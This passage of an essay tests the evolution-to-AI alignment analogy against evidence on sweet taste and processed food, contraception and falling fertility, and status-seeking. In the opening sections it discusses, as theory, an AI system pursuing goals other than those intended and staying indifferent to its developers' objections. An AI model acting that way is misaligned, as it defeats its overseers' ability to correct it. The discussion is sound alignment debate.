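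Cannell and one of his critics also disagree about how much success is enough, so they could agree on every fact about the future and still reach opposite verdicts. Cannell counts any outcome well short of extinction as a success, and compares a stricter standard to calling a billionaire a failure for not owning all the world's wealth. The critic guessed that humans would eventually achieve about 1 percent of what a process devoted to copying genes could have achieved, and called that a failure.

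By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had conceded that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future, so it makes little sense to say that humans betrayed its values. TekhneMakre kept a narrower claim, close to inner misalignment, that selecting hard for one thing can produce a capable planner that pursues another. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he isn't reassured. He thinks people wouldn't give up their own aims even if evolution could object, and he expects an AI system to be just as indifferent to its developers' objections.

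### The remaining questions of fact

Even if everyone adopted the same standard, they would still disagree about how closely each human drive is tied to reproduction. Sotala's case is strongest for the desire to have and protect children, which still leads fairly directly to descendants. It is weaker for sexual desire and the taste for sweetness. The desire for status is harder to judge, and some writers think selection instilled it especially well. Averaging over these drives would hide the differences that matter most for the analogy.

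Another question is whether gradient descent gives developers more control over a system's goals than natural selection had over human ones. Pope argues that it does, while pessimists stress that many different goals would fit the same training data. Peralice adds that evolution's failure to instill an abstract goal is very weak evidence about AI, because a genome would have to produce that goal in every adult, whatever their upbringing. Experiments on AI systems can test the question much more directly than human history can.

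Cannell and Soares also disagree about whether small gaps between a system's goals and the intended ones grow as the system becomes more capable. Cannell thinks human drives have stayed close enough to fitness through an enormous increase in human power, and he expects something similar from AI. Soares accepts that people love their children, but argues that two goals that nearly coincide in ordinary conditions can lead to very different actions when an agent has enough power to pursue either one to an extreme.

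## Sweet taste and processed food

The desire for sweet food is the evolution analogy's standard example of a drive that is no longer useful. In ancestral conditions, a sweet taste meant energy, and more energy usually meant more surviving children. These two links can fail separately. Sucralose breaks the first because it tastes sweet but supplies practically no energy. Toffee does supply energy, but it may break the second link, because someone who already has plenty to eat may gain nothing from more. Nobody disputes the first break, which is a matter of chemistry. The second is a claim about how many children people leave, and the evidence for it is much weaker than popular versions of the argument suggest.

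### Fruit, honey and sucralose

People taste sweetness through a receptor made of two proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, which sit side by side in the membrane of certain taste bud cells. When a sugar molecule binds to a pocket in TAS1R2, the receptor changes shape, and the cell signals to a nerve that leads to the brain. The receptor responds to a molecule's shape and chemistry, not to its energy content. According to the review *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, sucralose and aspartame bind to the same pocket as most natural sweeteners.

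Sucralose is ordinary sugar with chlorine atoms in three places. It is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, and the body breaks down very little of it. A can of cola contains about 39 grams of sugar, or 156 calories. About 65 milligrams of sucralose would taste just as sweet and provide essentially no calories.

Ancestral humans rarely ate anything that tasted sweet but supplied little energy. Their sweet foods were mainly ripe fruit and honey. Honey is about 80 percent sugar, and it provides roughly 15 percent of the calories eaten by the Hadza, a people in Tanzania, some of whom still hunt and gather. One natural exception is a West African fruit containing brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans but supplies very little energy. Gorillas have mutations in the gene for TAS1R3 that may stop them from tasting it. If so, selection corrected this mismatch between taste and energy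 in gorillas, much as an engineer might correct a faulty reward, but far more slowly.

Diet soda probably satisfies only part of the drive for sugar, which seems to involve the gut as well as the tongue. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University let mice choose between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both equally at first, but within two days they drank almost nothing but the sugar water, because cells in the gut respond to sugar itself. The evidence for a similar gut response in humans is less direct.

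### What cats lost

Cats are indifferent to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to a 247-letter deletion in the DNA of the sweet-receptor gene TAS1R2. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so the deletion garbles everything after it, and a stop signal soon cuts the protein short. Li and colleagues found the same deletion in every domestic cat they checked, and in a tiger and a cheetah. The gene also has other harmful mutations, which suggests that selection no longer removes them.

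Other meat-eating lineages lost TAS1R2 independently, according to *A Matter of Taste*. Across carnivores as a group, though, mutations that alter the protein have accumulated more slowly than silent ones, which is consistent with selection removing harmful mutations where the gene was still useful. Birds also lost TAS1R2 long ago, but hummingbirds, which live on nectar, evolved a way to taste sugar with a receptor for amino acids. Ferrets and Canadian otters eat meat but still have an intact TAS1R2, and nobody knows whether the ancestors of cats gave up plants before or after the gene stopped working.

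This is good evidence that tasting sugar raised fitness in animals that ate it. But the evidence covers millions of years, and a gene that stopped being useful to humans in 1950 would look the same today as one that is still useful.

### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some animals respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one when it exaggerates the features they respond to. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. An oystercatcher, a shorebird, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg and ignored its own. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill, and they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

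Ice cream's combination of sugar and fat is more likely than its sweetness to exceed what natural foods offer. Ice cream is only about one-fifth sugar, much less than honey, but few natural foods apart from milk contain much sugar and fat together. In a 2018 experiment, people bid more money for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with only one of them, even though they liked the snacks equally and the calories were the same.

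It is harder to judge whether processed food in general is supernormal. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* points out that people can rate only a few products at a time, and that ingredient definitions are based only on the amounts of fat, sugar and salt. Measuring how much people eat is closer to Tinbergen's experiments with gulls.

### Feeding trials

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives, such as packaged cakes, soft drinks and many breakfast cereals. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had 20 adults live on a hospital research ward for four weeks and eat an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt. They provided about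 twice as much food as anyone needed and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet.

Sweetness doesn't seem to explain the difference. People ate almost the same amount of sugar on both diets (93 and 97 grams a day) and found the meals about equally pleasant. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and those meals had about 85 percent more calories per gram, excluding drinks. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, compared two ultra-processed diets, one with textures that take longer to eat. Their 41 participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet. So modern food can produce a supernormal response, but the exaggerated feature may be how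 quickly people can consume its calories.

*Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test of sweetness, the Sweet Tooth trial. For six months, three groups of adults got about 10 to 15, 25 to 30 or 40 to 45 percent of their energy from sweet-tasting foods. Afterwards, the groups did not differ in weight or in how much they liked sweetness. The review also covers a trial in which people who had recently lost weight tried to keep it off for a year. Those who replaced sugar with sweeteners kept off 1.6 kilograms more than those who avoided sweeteners. One of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners. Sucralose and similar sweeteners, which the analogy uses as an example of a drive gone astray, may therefore help their users a little.

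*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest trial of processed food so far, with a milder result than Hall's. Food was delivered to 55 overweight or obese adults in England, who were to spend eight weeks on each of two diets that followed official nutrition advice, one minimally processed and the other ultra-processed. People lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. Before the trial, they had been getting about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so better nutrition probably helped them even on the ultra-processed diet.

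Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that the diets in these trials differed in much besides processing. He adds that 18 percent of Dicken's participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultraprocessed one. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 percent to almost 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet hardly changed. This is evidence against blaming processing alone, although the products within the category may have changed a lot.

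### The end of sugar rationing

None of these trials lasted long enough to show disease, but the end of sugar rationing in Britain in September 1953 allowed researchers to study long-term effects. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) compared adults conceived shortly before and shortly after rationing ended. Those who had spent their early life under rationing had about a 35 percent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20 percent lower risk of high blood pressure. Those who did develop these conditions developed diabetes about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later.

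The 1953 cutoff separates low from high sugar intake less cleanly than it appears to. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, criticizes a later study that used the same cutoff to examine cancer. Household sugar intake rose from 41 to 63 grams a day before the cutoff and averaged about 72 grams afterward, so roughly 70 percent of the increase preceded it. Other foods were also becoming easier to get. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Reply to Cirillo*, moved the cutoff to earlier dates and got nearly the same results for cancer. But they accept that they measured the effects of living under rationing, not the effects of a particular dose of sugar.

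A different episode, in which Britain lifted the rationing of sweets for a few months in 1949 and then brought it back, points the other way. *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health* (van den Berg, von Hinke and Wang, 2025) found that people who were in the womb during those months later had slightly more schooling and a slightly lower body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), with no detectable effect on diabetes. The exposure was brief and ended before or soon after birth, so the two findings could both be right. Together they make it plausible that early sugar has a long-term effect on health, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

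### Health and fitness

Type 2 diabetes usually appears in middle age or later, when most people have already had all their children. A disease that appears that late can shorten a life by ten years and barely affect the number of descendants. Popular versions of the argument often overlook this and treat harm to health as loss of fitness.

The effect may not be zero, because older people help raise their grandchildren. Suppose for every ten women with diabetes, one fewer grandchild survives because the women can help less. If we weight a relative's extra offspring by relatedness, as before, each woman's inclusive fitness falls by 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 on average, or 2.5 percent if she has two children. Selection can act on a difference of that size, but only over many generations.

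Obesity can affect reproduction earlier. In a Dutch study of about 3,000 women who were having trouble conceiving, each point of BMI above 29 went with a roughly 4 percent lower chance of pregnancy without treatment. At a BMI of 35, the chance would be about a fifth lower than at 29. The evidence for men is weaker. The review *Ultra-processed food intake and male reproductive function* describes a 2025 trial in which 43 young men spent three weeks on an ultra-processed diet and three on an unprocessed one. On the ultra-processed diet, a hormone that helps regulate sperm production fell. Sperm also seemed to move less well, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three weeks is shorter than the time it takes to make sperm, and the trial didn't measure whether anyone had trouble fathering a child.

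Difficulty conceiving matters to fitness only if people end up with fewer children, and the evidence on whether heavier people do is mixed. In the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, heavier women had slightly more children. In 2010 a team of biologists predicted from this that selection would make the town's women a little stouter. But pregnancy itself adds weight, so having children may partly explain why these women were heavier. In another American study, people who were obese in early adulthood went on to have fewer children, partly because fewer of them married. Some of that reduction may come from other people's attitudes to obesity and could differ between societies.

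Plentiful food has also kept many children alive. In the hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have studied, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. In rich countries today, fewer than one in a hundred do. Vaccines, clean water and medicine account for much of this decline, but food matters too, because hungry children are more likely to die of infections. If better nutrition alone raised survival from 50 to 55 percent, 10 percent more children would survive, and diet-related infertility would have to prevent about 9 percent of births to cancel that gain.

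This is a reason to doubt that the modern food supply as a whole has lowered fitness, but it doesn't show that a strong liking for sweetness still helps someone who has enough to eat.

### Drugs that suppress appetite

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that reduces appetite. In a 2021 trial of 1,961 overweight or obese adults, those who took it lost 14.9 percent of their weight on average in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent for those on a placebo. The drug suppresses the drive to eat only while people take it, and participants whom the researchers followed for a year after they stopped regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

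People take weight-loss drugs to be healthier, to look better or to stop thinking about food all day, and hardly anyone takes them to leave more descendants. Pessimists about AI can therefore cite the drugs as a case of an intelligent creature altering a drive that selection gave it, once it had the means, to serve its other drives. Optimists can answer that the result is benign, because technology is repairing a problem that earlier technology caused. The drugs may even raise fitness, since weight loss often restores ovulation in women whose obesity had interrupted it.

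On balance, the drugs support the pessimists more on the question of control, because any gain in fitness is a side effect and the same people would be just as free to take a pill that removed their wish for children. The drugs support the optimists on how bad the mismatch is, because people could notice their overeating, dislike it and treat it. They could do this because they cared about their health and appearance for other reasons, whereas an AI system with an unwanted drive might have no such reason to correct it.

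### How to measure the break

The fitness effect of a sweet tooth today is how many more or fewer surviving children people have if they like sweetness more, all else being equal. Researchers could estimate it from genetic data. Van den Berg and colleagues used an index that combines many genetic variants to predict how much sugar a person eats. People who score one standard deviation higher on the index get, on average, 0.4 percentage points more of their diet from sugar. The data came from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers that also asks how many children people have. Having children can't change a person's genes, so comparing the index with the number of children would avoid the problem in the Framingham data.

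The sample is large enough to detect an effect of 0.005 children per standard deviation of the index, or about 0.3 percent of the average of 1.8. If the number of children has a standard deviation of about 1.2, the standard error would be roughly 1.2 / √500,000 = 0.0017 children. The main difficulty is that the same variants might affect schooling or personality, which also influence family size. Comparing siblings would help with confounding from family background, but not with genes that have several effects. The volunteers are also healthier than the general population.

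If people with a higher index had more children, the liking for sweetness would still be serving fitness, even if it damaged their arteries. If they had the same number of children as other people, the drive would no longer affect fitness, which is enough to support the modest claim that a drive can outlast its function. Only a clearly lower number of children would show that the drive now reduces fitness.

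## Sexual desire, contraception and family size

Contraception is the most common example in the evolution analogy because it separates a drive from reproduction so completely. A couple who always use effective contraception will have no children, whereas someone who drinks diet soda can still have a large family. In the usual account, sexual desire evolved because it led to babies, and technology later broke that connection. Birth rates have fallen, but the decline began long before modern contraceptives, and much of it reflects how many children people want.

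### Birth rates and descendants

A country's total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they are now. Where few children die, a rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable without migration. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest revision, the world rate is 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990 and about 5 in 1950.

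Voronoi's *Total Fertility Rates By Country* shows that national fertility rates in 2024 ranged from about 6 children per woman in Chad to about 0.7 in South Korea. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists the UN's 2026 estimates for the 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia is above replacement, at 2.27, while India is at 1.93. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick go further than the UN, saying in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) that humanity as a whole is probably now below replacement for the first time.

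Small differences in family size compound over generations. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so a grandchild has a quarter on average and a great-grandchild an eighth. The last column of the table shows the number of great-grandchildren multiplied by an eighth. A result of 1 means each founder has been exactly replaced.

| Founding couple | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | Copies of each founder's genes |
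|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two children, and two in every later family | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Four children, but two in every later family | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Four children in every family | 4 | 16 | 64 | 8 |

At South Korea's current rate, 100 people would have only about five great-grandchildren between them.

For most of human history, couples averaged about two surviving children. If the population grew from 10,000 to 5 million over 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, the average couple left 2.003 children who went on to reproduce. Ancestral mothers gave birth more often than that, but many of their children died. People today therefore raise far fewer children to adulthood than they could, but not far fewer than their distant ancestors did.

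### The drives behind parenthood

Sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants, because children need years of care to survive. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala therefore distinguishes between the desire for sex, the desire to have children and the desire to look after existing children.

Contraception breaks only the link between sex and conception. It doesn't affect the wish for children, and couples who want a baby stop using it. Parents often come to love a baby they never planned, so in the past sex and attachment could produce a family even if nobody had wished for one. Contraception prevents the unplanned birth and therefore the attachment that would have followed, so the number of births depends mostly on how many children people want in advance. Natural selection may never have made that wish very strong,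 because families could form without it.

The desire for children is strong enough to make most people parents. Sotala cites a 2022 Michigan survey in which 22 percent of adults neither had children nor wanted any, though some of the other 78 percent were undecided. Fertility treatment, the reverse of contraception, provides children without sex, and more than ten million people now alive were conceived through in vitro fertilization. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight gives modern people an admittedly made-up score of 7 out of 10 for how strongly they still pursue parenting. It reflects both the trouble people take to freeze eggs or adopt and the fact that most Westerners could have more children if they cared more about it.

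One of dynomight's readers points out that people accept some substitutes much more easily than others. Most would eat a calorie-free sweet that tasted like the real thing, and they have no objection to a pill that allows sex without pregnancy. But a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child would seem deeply wrong. The reader suspects that humans evolved a resistance to counterfeits of the things that matter most. This is a guess, and pets may already be a popular partial substitute for children. Japan has more pet cats and dogs than children under 15, though many pet owners are parents too.

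### Wanted children and unplanned pregnancies

People in rich countries generally want more children than they have, but not many more. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans on average considered 2.7 children ideal for a family, while the country's fertility rate was about 1.6. People tend to give lower numbers when asked about their own plans, often close to two. Demographers who compared 19 European countries and the United States found that women born in the early 1970s had fewer children than their generation had intended in its early twenties. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14 countries for a 2025 report and found that nearly one in five adults of childbearing age expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and that money was the most common obstacle.

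If everyone had the number of children they planned, fertility in many rich countries would return to roughly replacement level, still far below the biological limit. Married women among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control, averaged about ten children in the early twentieth century. For most people now, one or two children seem to satisfy most of the desire for children.

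The size of completed families fits this account. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women have over their whole lives, because annual rates can dip when women merely postpone births. In the advanced economies they studied, childlessness explains only 38 percent of the decline, so parents who stop at one or two children account for more of it than childlessness does. They add that in many populations, the average would be below replacement even if it counted only women who have children.

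Sexual desire still leads to many unplanned births. Researchers at the Guttmacher Institute and the World Health Organization estimated that women had 121 million unintended pregnancies a year between 2015 and 2019, 48 percent of all pregnancies. About 61 percent of the unintended pregnancies ended in abortion and others ended in miscarriage, which leaves tens of millions of births a year. But some of the mothers had wanted a baby later, so not every unplanned birth increased the final size of a family.

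The economist Lant Pritchett compared countries in 1994 and found that differences in the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in the number they had, which suggests that better contraception by itself would change family size little. Women may adjust their stated wishes to the children they already have, but Pritchett got similar results with measures designed to avoid this. A program in Matlab, Bangladesh, suggests a larger role for contraception. From 1977, health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes, and fertility there fell roughly 15 percent below that of comparison villages. This effect was substantial, but small compared with Bangladesh's overall fall from nearly 7 children per woman to about 2.

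### Birth control before the pill

Fertility in France began to fall in the second half of the eighteenth century, about a hundred years earlier than in most of Europe. French women had more than five children on average around 1750, about three and a half by 1850 and fewer than three by 1900. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal to limit births, along with abstinence and abortion. The pill became legal in France only in 1967. In England and Sweden, fertility was below two children per woman by the mid-1930s, a generation before the first contraceptive pill went on sale.

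People in other places limited births without modern methods too. In northwestern Europe, women commonly waited until their mid-twenties to marry, and a tenth or more never did. During the fertility decline in rural Aragón, Spain, some couples had their last child earlier, according to *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*. Short parents, who tended to be poorer, were especially likely to do so, and children in these smaller families grew taller on average.

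Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things, and his main evidence is that some foragers relied on infanticide. According to an anthropology book he quotes, the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed only three per family. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

But limiting births doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. Parents who abandon a baby they can't carry may save its older sibling. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an animal can have the most births without having the most descendants. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in 1986 that the four-year gaps between births among the !Kung of southern Africa left mothers with more surviving children than shorter gaps would have. Later studies of foragers have not consistently found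 birth spacing so close to the optimum. The forager evidence supports Sotala's case only if having more children would also add little to modern couples' fitness, which is unlikely because so few children now die.

Modern contraceptives gave people much finer control over conception. In ordinary use, about 20 percent of couples who rely on withdrawal conceive within a year, compared with 7 percent on the pill and less than 1 percent with an intrauterine device (IUD). A woman who has her last wanted child at 30 and stays fertile for another 15 years could expect almost three more pregnancies with withdrawal, but about 0.1 with an IUD.

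In 1966 Romania's government took away much of this control by banning most abortions at a time when modern contraceptives were hard to get. The fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 in a year. But people found other ways to avoid births, including illegal abortions that killed thousands of women, and by the early 1980s the rate was between 2 and 2.5. Restricting abortion had a large effect in the short run, but fertility fell most of the way back because people still wanted small families.

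This history makes contraception a poor example of a loophole in a built-in reward. French peasants had the same urges as their grandparents but made different decisions about children. Historians still disagree about why, and their suggestions include a weaker Church, inheritance laws that divided farms among all the children, and lower child mortality. For AI developers, this is partly reassuring because the change took generations instead of arriving in the late burst that Yudkowsky describes, so an observer would have had time to notice it, but closing the loophole would not have reversed it.

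### Small families and later generations

Small families may be a better reproductive strategy than they seem. Parents with fewer children can give each child more food, schooling and property, and those children might then have more children themselves. For parents of two children to have as many grandchildren as parents of four, each of the two would need to have twice as many children as each of the four.

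In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with moderate numbers of children ended up with the most grandchildren. They found that the number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with the number of children. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but they did not have correspondingly fewer children themselves. Most of the men had far fewer children than would have maximized their number of grandchildren.

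The benefits of a small family might take more than two generations to appear. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) therefore followed about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. Members of smaller families did better at school, went further in education and earned more, and the advantage lasted for up to four generations. It was largest in families that were already well off. But small families had fewer descendants in the long run, despite their higher social position.

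Neither study can rule out that prosperous families survive rare disasters better. Sweden had no war or famine on its territory in those years, so Goodman and colleagues could not test this. But if one couple has half as many great-grandchildren as another, those descendants would need to be twice as likely to survive to leave as many survivors, which is a lot to expect from an inheritance passed down over a century.

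Having fewer children may have been an advantage for some people in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, which covered three generations and recorded whether each family owned land. Among the landless, each extra child added less to the mother's fitness than the last, because fewer of her children survived and reproduced. Landowning families showed no such decline.

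Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) suggest that parents evolved to keep investing in a child as long as the investment noticeably improves the child's prospects. This tendency was useful among foragers, whose children could learn only so many useful skills. But modern economies reward more and more schooling, so parents keep spending on the children they have instead of having another. The review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* contrasts this with the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, in which contraception separates sex from reproduction and selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. Both can be true, but Kaplan's version fits the Swedish results better. The proxy drive in this version is different: it is parents' concern for their children's success, which is as strong as ever but now leads them to have fewer children.

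### Why so few men rush to donate sperm

If people wanted to spread their genes, men would compete to donate sperm, as Byrnes observed in his story about Ev. Dynomight calls gamete donation the best reproductive strategy available today and mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 children. A Dutch court that barred him from further donations in 2023 put the number at 550 or more. Since each child inherits half his genes, even 550 children would carry the equivalent of 275 copies of his genome, compared with one for a father of two.

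Sperm donation is rare partly because opportunities are limited. Clinics reject many applicants, and British rules limit each donor to helping ten families. In a study of men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in 2018 and 2019, fewer than 4 percent became donors. But more than half of the applicants withdrew voluntarily, which would be strange if they cared mainly about passing on their genes.

The lack of eager sperm donors is good evidence that men don't value copies of their genes for their own sake, but much weaker evidence about whether they want children. A donor usually doesn't raise the children or even meet them when they are young, so donation doesn't satisfy a desire to have a family or care for one. A man who would give up his career for his daughter might still dislike the idea of having 500 children he doesn't know.

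Dynomight describes two ways to read this. In the first, selection gave people goals such as friendship, sex and parenthood, which they still pursue fairly well but which don't lead them to donate. The second treats donation as an oddity and blames low birth rates on a weak desire for children. The second reading explains more of the fall in fertility, because hardly anyone has fewer children as a result of not donating. But donation is the more revealing test of what people want, because it involves almost nothing of reproduction except passing on genes.

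Selection has also had very little time to act. Suppose a gene variant made one male carrier in a hundred father 200 children through sperm donation, and nobody capped the number. Male carriers would average four children instead of two, while female carriers would still average two. The variant would become about 1.5 times as common each generation. Starting at one in a million, it would reach half the population in about 34 generations, or roughly 1,000 years.

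### Selection on family size today

Contraception may also have strengthened selection on the wish for children. That wish made little difference to family size when couples had little control over births, but it now matters a great deal, so any genes that strengthen it should spread.

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that the heritability of family size was near zero before the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. In modern populations, most estimates are between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from almost nothing to between 0.4 and 0.5 as fertility fell. Genome studies of unrelated people give lower estimates, around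 0.1, partly because they miss rare variants.

Parents and children also resemble each other in family size. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that early research on upper-class British families found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21. A heritability of 0.3 would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.15 between a mother and her daughter, which is within that range, though upbringing could explain some of the resemblance. The link can also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, it was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

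In Denmark, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8 percent of a group born in 1968 and 1969, but had 15.1 percent of the group's children by the end of 1994. The group was only about 26 by then, so some of the difference may come from having children earlier. The statistician Ronald Fisher found in 1930 that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had had. If these figures applied to both sexes in a population that otherwise averaged two children per couple, a couple with four children would have about 21 great-grandchildren, compared with 16 if their descendants averaged two children and 64 if their descendants all had four.

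Collins and Page turned this tendency into a forecast for countries that have already been through the transition:

Δf = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

Here Δf is the change in the fertility rate over five years, apart from random fluctuations, f is the current rate, h² is the heritability, and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation. The term θ is the average size of the families children grow up in, which is larger than the average number of children per mother. If three mothers have one, two and three children, they average two each, but the six children come from families that average (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 6 = 2.33, because big families contain more of the children.

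Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, so θ always equals f + 1. With a heritability of 0.3 and six five-year periods per generation, fertility rises by 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 each period, no matter how low it is. South Korea's fertility rate would rise from 0.75 to 2.1 in 135 years. For the world, they projected a fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the same projections without heritability.

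So far, rich countries have moved in the opposite direction. The European Union's fertility rate fell from about 1.5 in 2015 to below 1.4 in 2023. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, which presented an earlier model, interpreted a rise in fertility in rich countries as the start of a lasting recovery to above replacement, but that rise soon reversed. This doesn't refute the genetic argument, because cultural change can easily hide a genetic increase of 0.3 children per generation, but it does make a forecast based on that increase alone unreliable. One of the two people who developed the 2018 model grants, in a comment under Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, that it is fair to question whether fertility will recover above replacement.

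In 2014 Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist published a model that includes culture. People inherit preferences from their parents but can also copy a way of life from others. In a population where everyone has many children, those who would prefer fewer have nobody to copy. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly and births drop. The people who don't adopt it then have more children, who tend to share their preferences, and fertility eventually recovers. But it may not recover if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing.

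The growth of a high-fertility group also depends on how many of its children stay. Suppose women in such a group have 1.2 daughters each, but only 80 percent of the daughters keep the group's habits. The next generation of high-fertility women is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times as large, so the group shrinks unless outsiders join. Amish families have about six children, or three per parent, and about 85 percent stay, so each generation is roughly 2.5 times the size of the last. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), expect groups of this kind, especially religious ones, to make extinction unlikely.

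It is uncertain whether enough groups will maintain high fertility. Fertility has been falling in high-fertility populations too, including every major group in India that researchers have compared. Geruso and Spears found no rebound in countries where lifetime births had become low, and they consider persistently low fertility likely.

Even if genes did bring about a recovery in fertility, people wouldn't necessarily come to want descendants. Selection would favor any trait that leads to more children under present conditions, which could include a fondness for babies, a tendency to have children early or carelessness with contraceptives. Collins and Page leave open which traits are responsible. If fertility rose because people were prone to forgetting the pill, the increase would last only until someone invented a contraceptive that didn't rely on memory.

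## Status-seeking and reproduction in modern institutions

People who put off having children often do so to finish a degree or establish a career, both of which bring status. Status is the deference or admiration a person gets from others, along with easier access to things people compete for. The evolution analogy usually treats the desire for status, like the taste for sweetness, as a drive that has stopped serving fitness. The evidence fits that account fairly well for women in many rich countries but much less well for men.

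### Dominance and prestige

People can gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others. *Dominance in humans* (Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) uses the hawk-dove game to explain why weaker animals submit to stronger ones. Two animals meet over some food, and each can either fight for it or offer to share. Suppose the food is worth 4 and losing a fight takes away 10. Two evenly matched fighters average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each, while an animal that gives way to a fighter gets 0. If both can tell who would probably win, the weaker one does best to yield, and the stronger one eats without a fight.

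Prestige comes from the ability to benefit others, especially through skill or knowledge. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that natural selection favored people who could spot the most successful members of a group and copy them. Learners defer to these members in exchange for getting close enough to learn from them. According to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, there is virtually no evidence of prestige in other species.

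Chen Zeng and colleagues think dominance still matters in humans, although language and weapons made bullying dangerous by letting victims plan an ambush. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) casts more doubt on the role of dominance. It compared ratings of 240 personal characteristics with their effects on status in 14 countries and found that people gave status mainly for traits that benefit others. Traits that only made someone better able to do harm added little to their status.

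Status could lead to more children by attracting partners, winning allies or securing resources. Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, compared these routes among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Men who were likely to win a fight and men with influence in the community had more children within marriage than other men their age. Fewer of the influential men's children died. Both groups had more affairs and more support from allies, but other people didn't give them more food. Marriage seemed to be the most important route, because influential men married women who had their first child younger.

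Men's status can be linked to having more children even without wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* studied the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, and found that men with more than one wife had more living children than other men their age. They were also more popular in a game where players chose whom to give gifts to.

### Men's status in 33 societies

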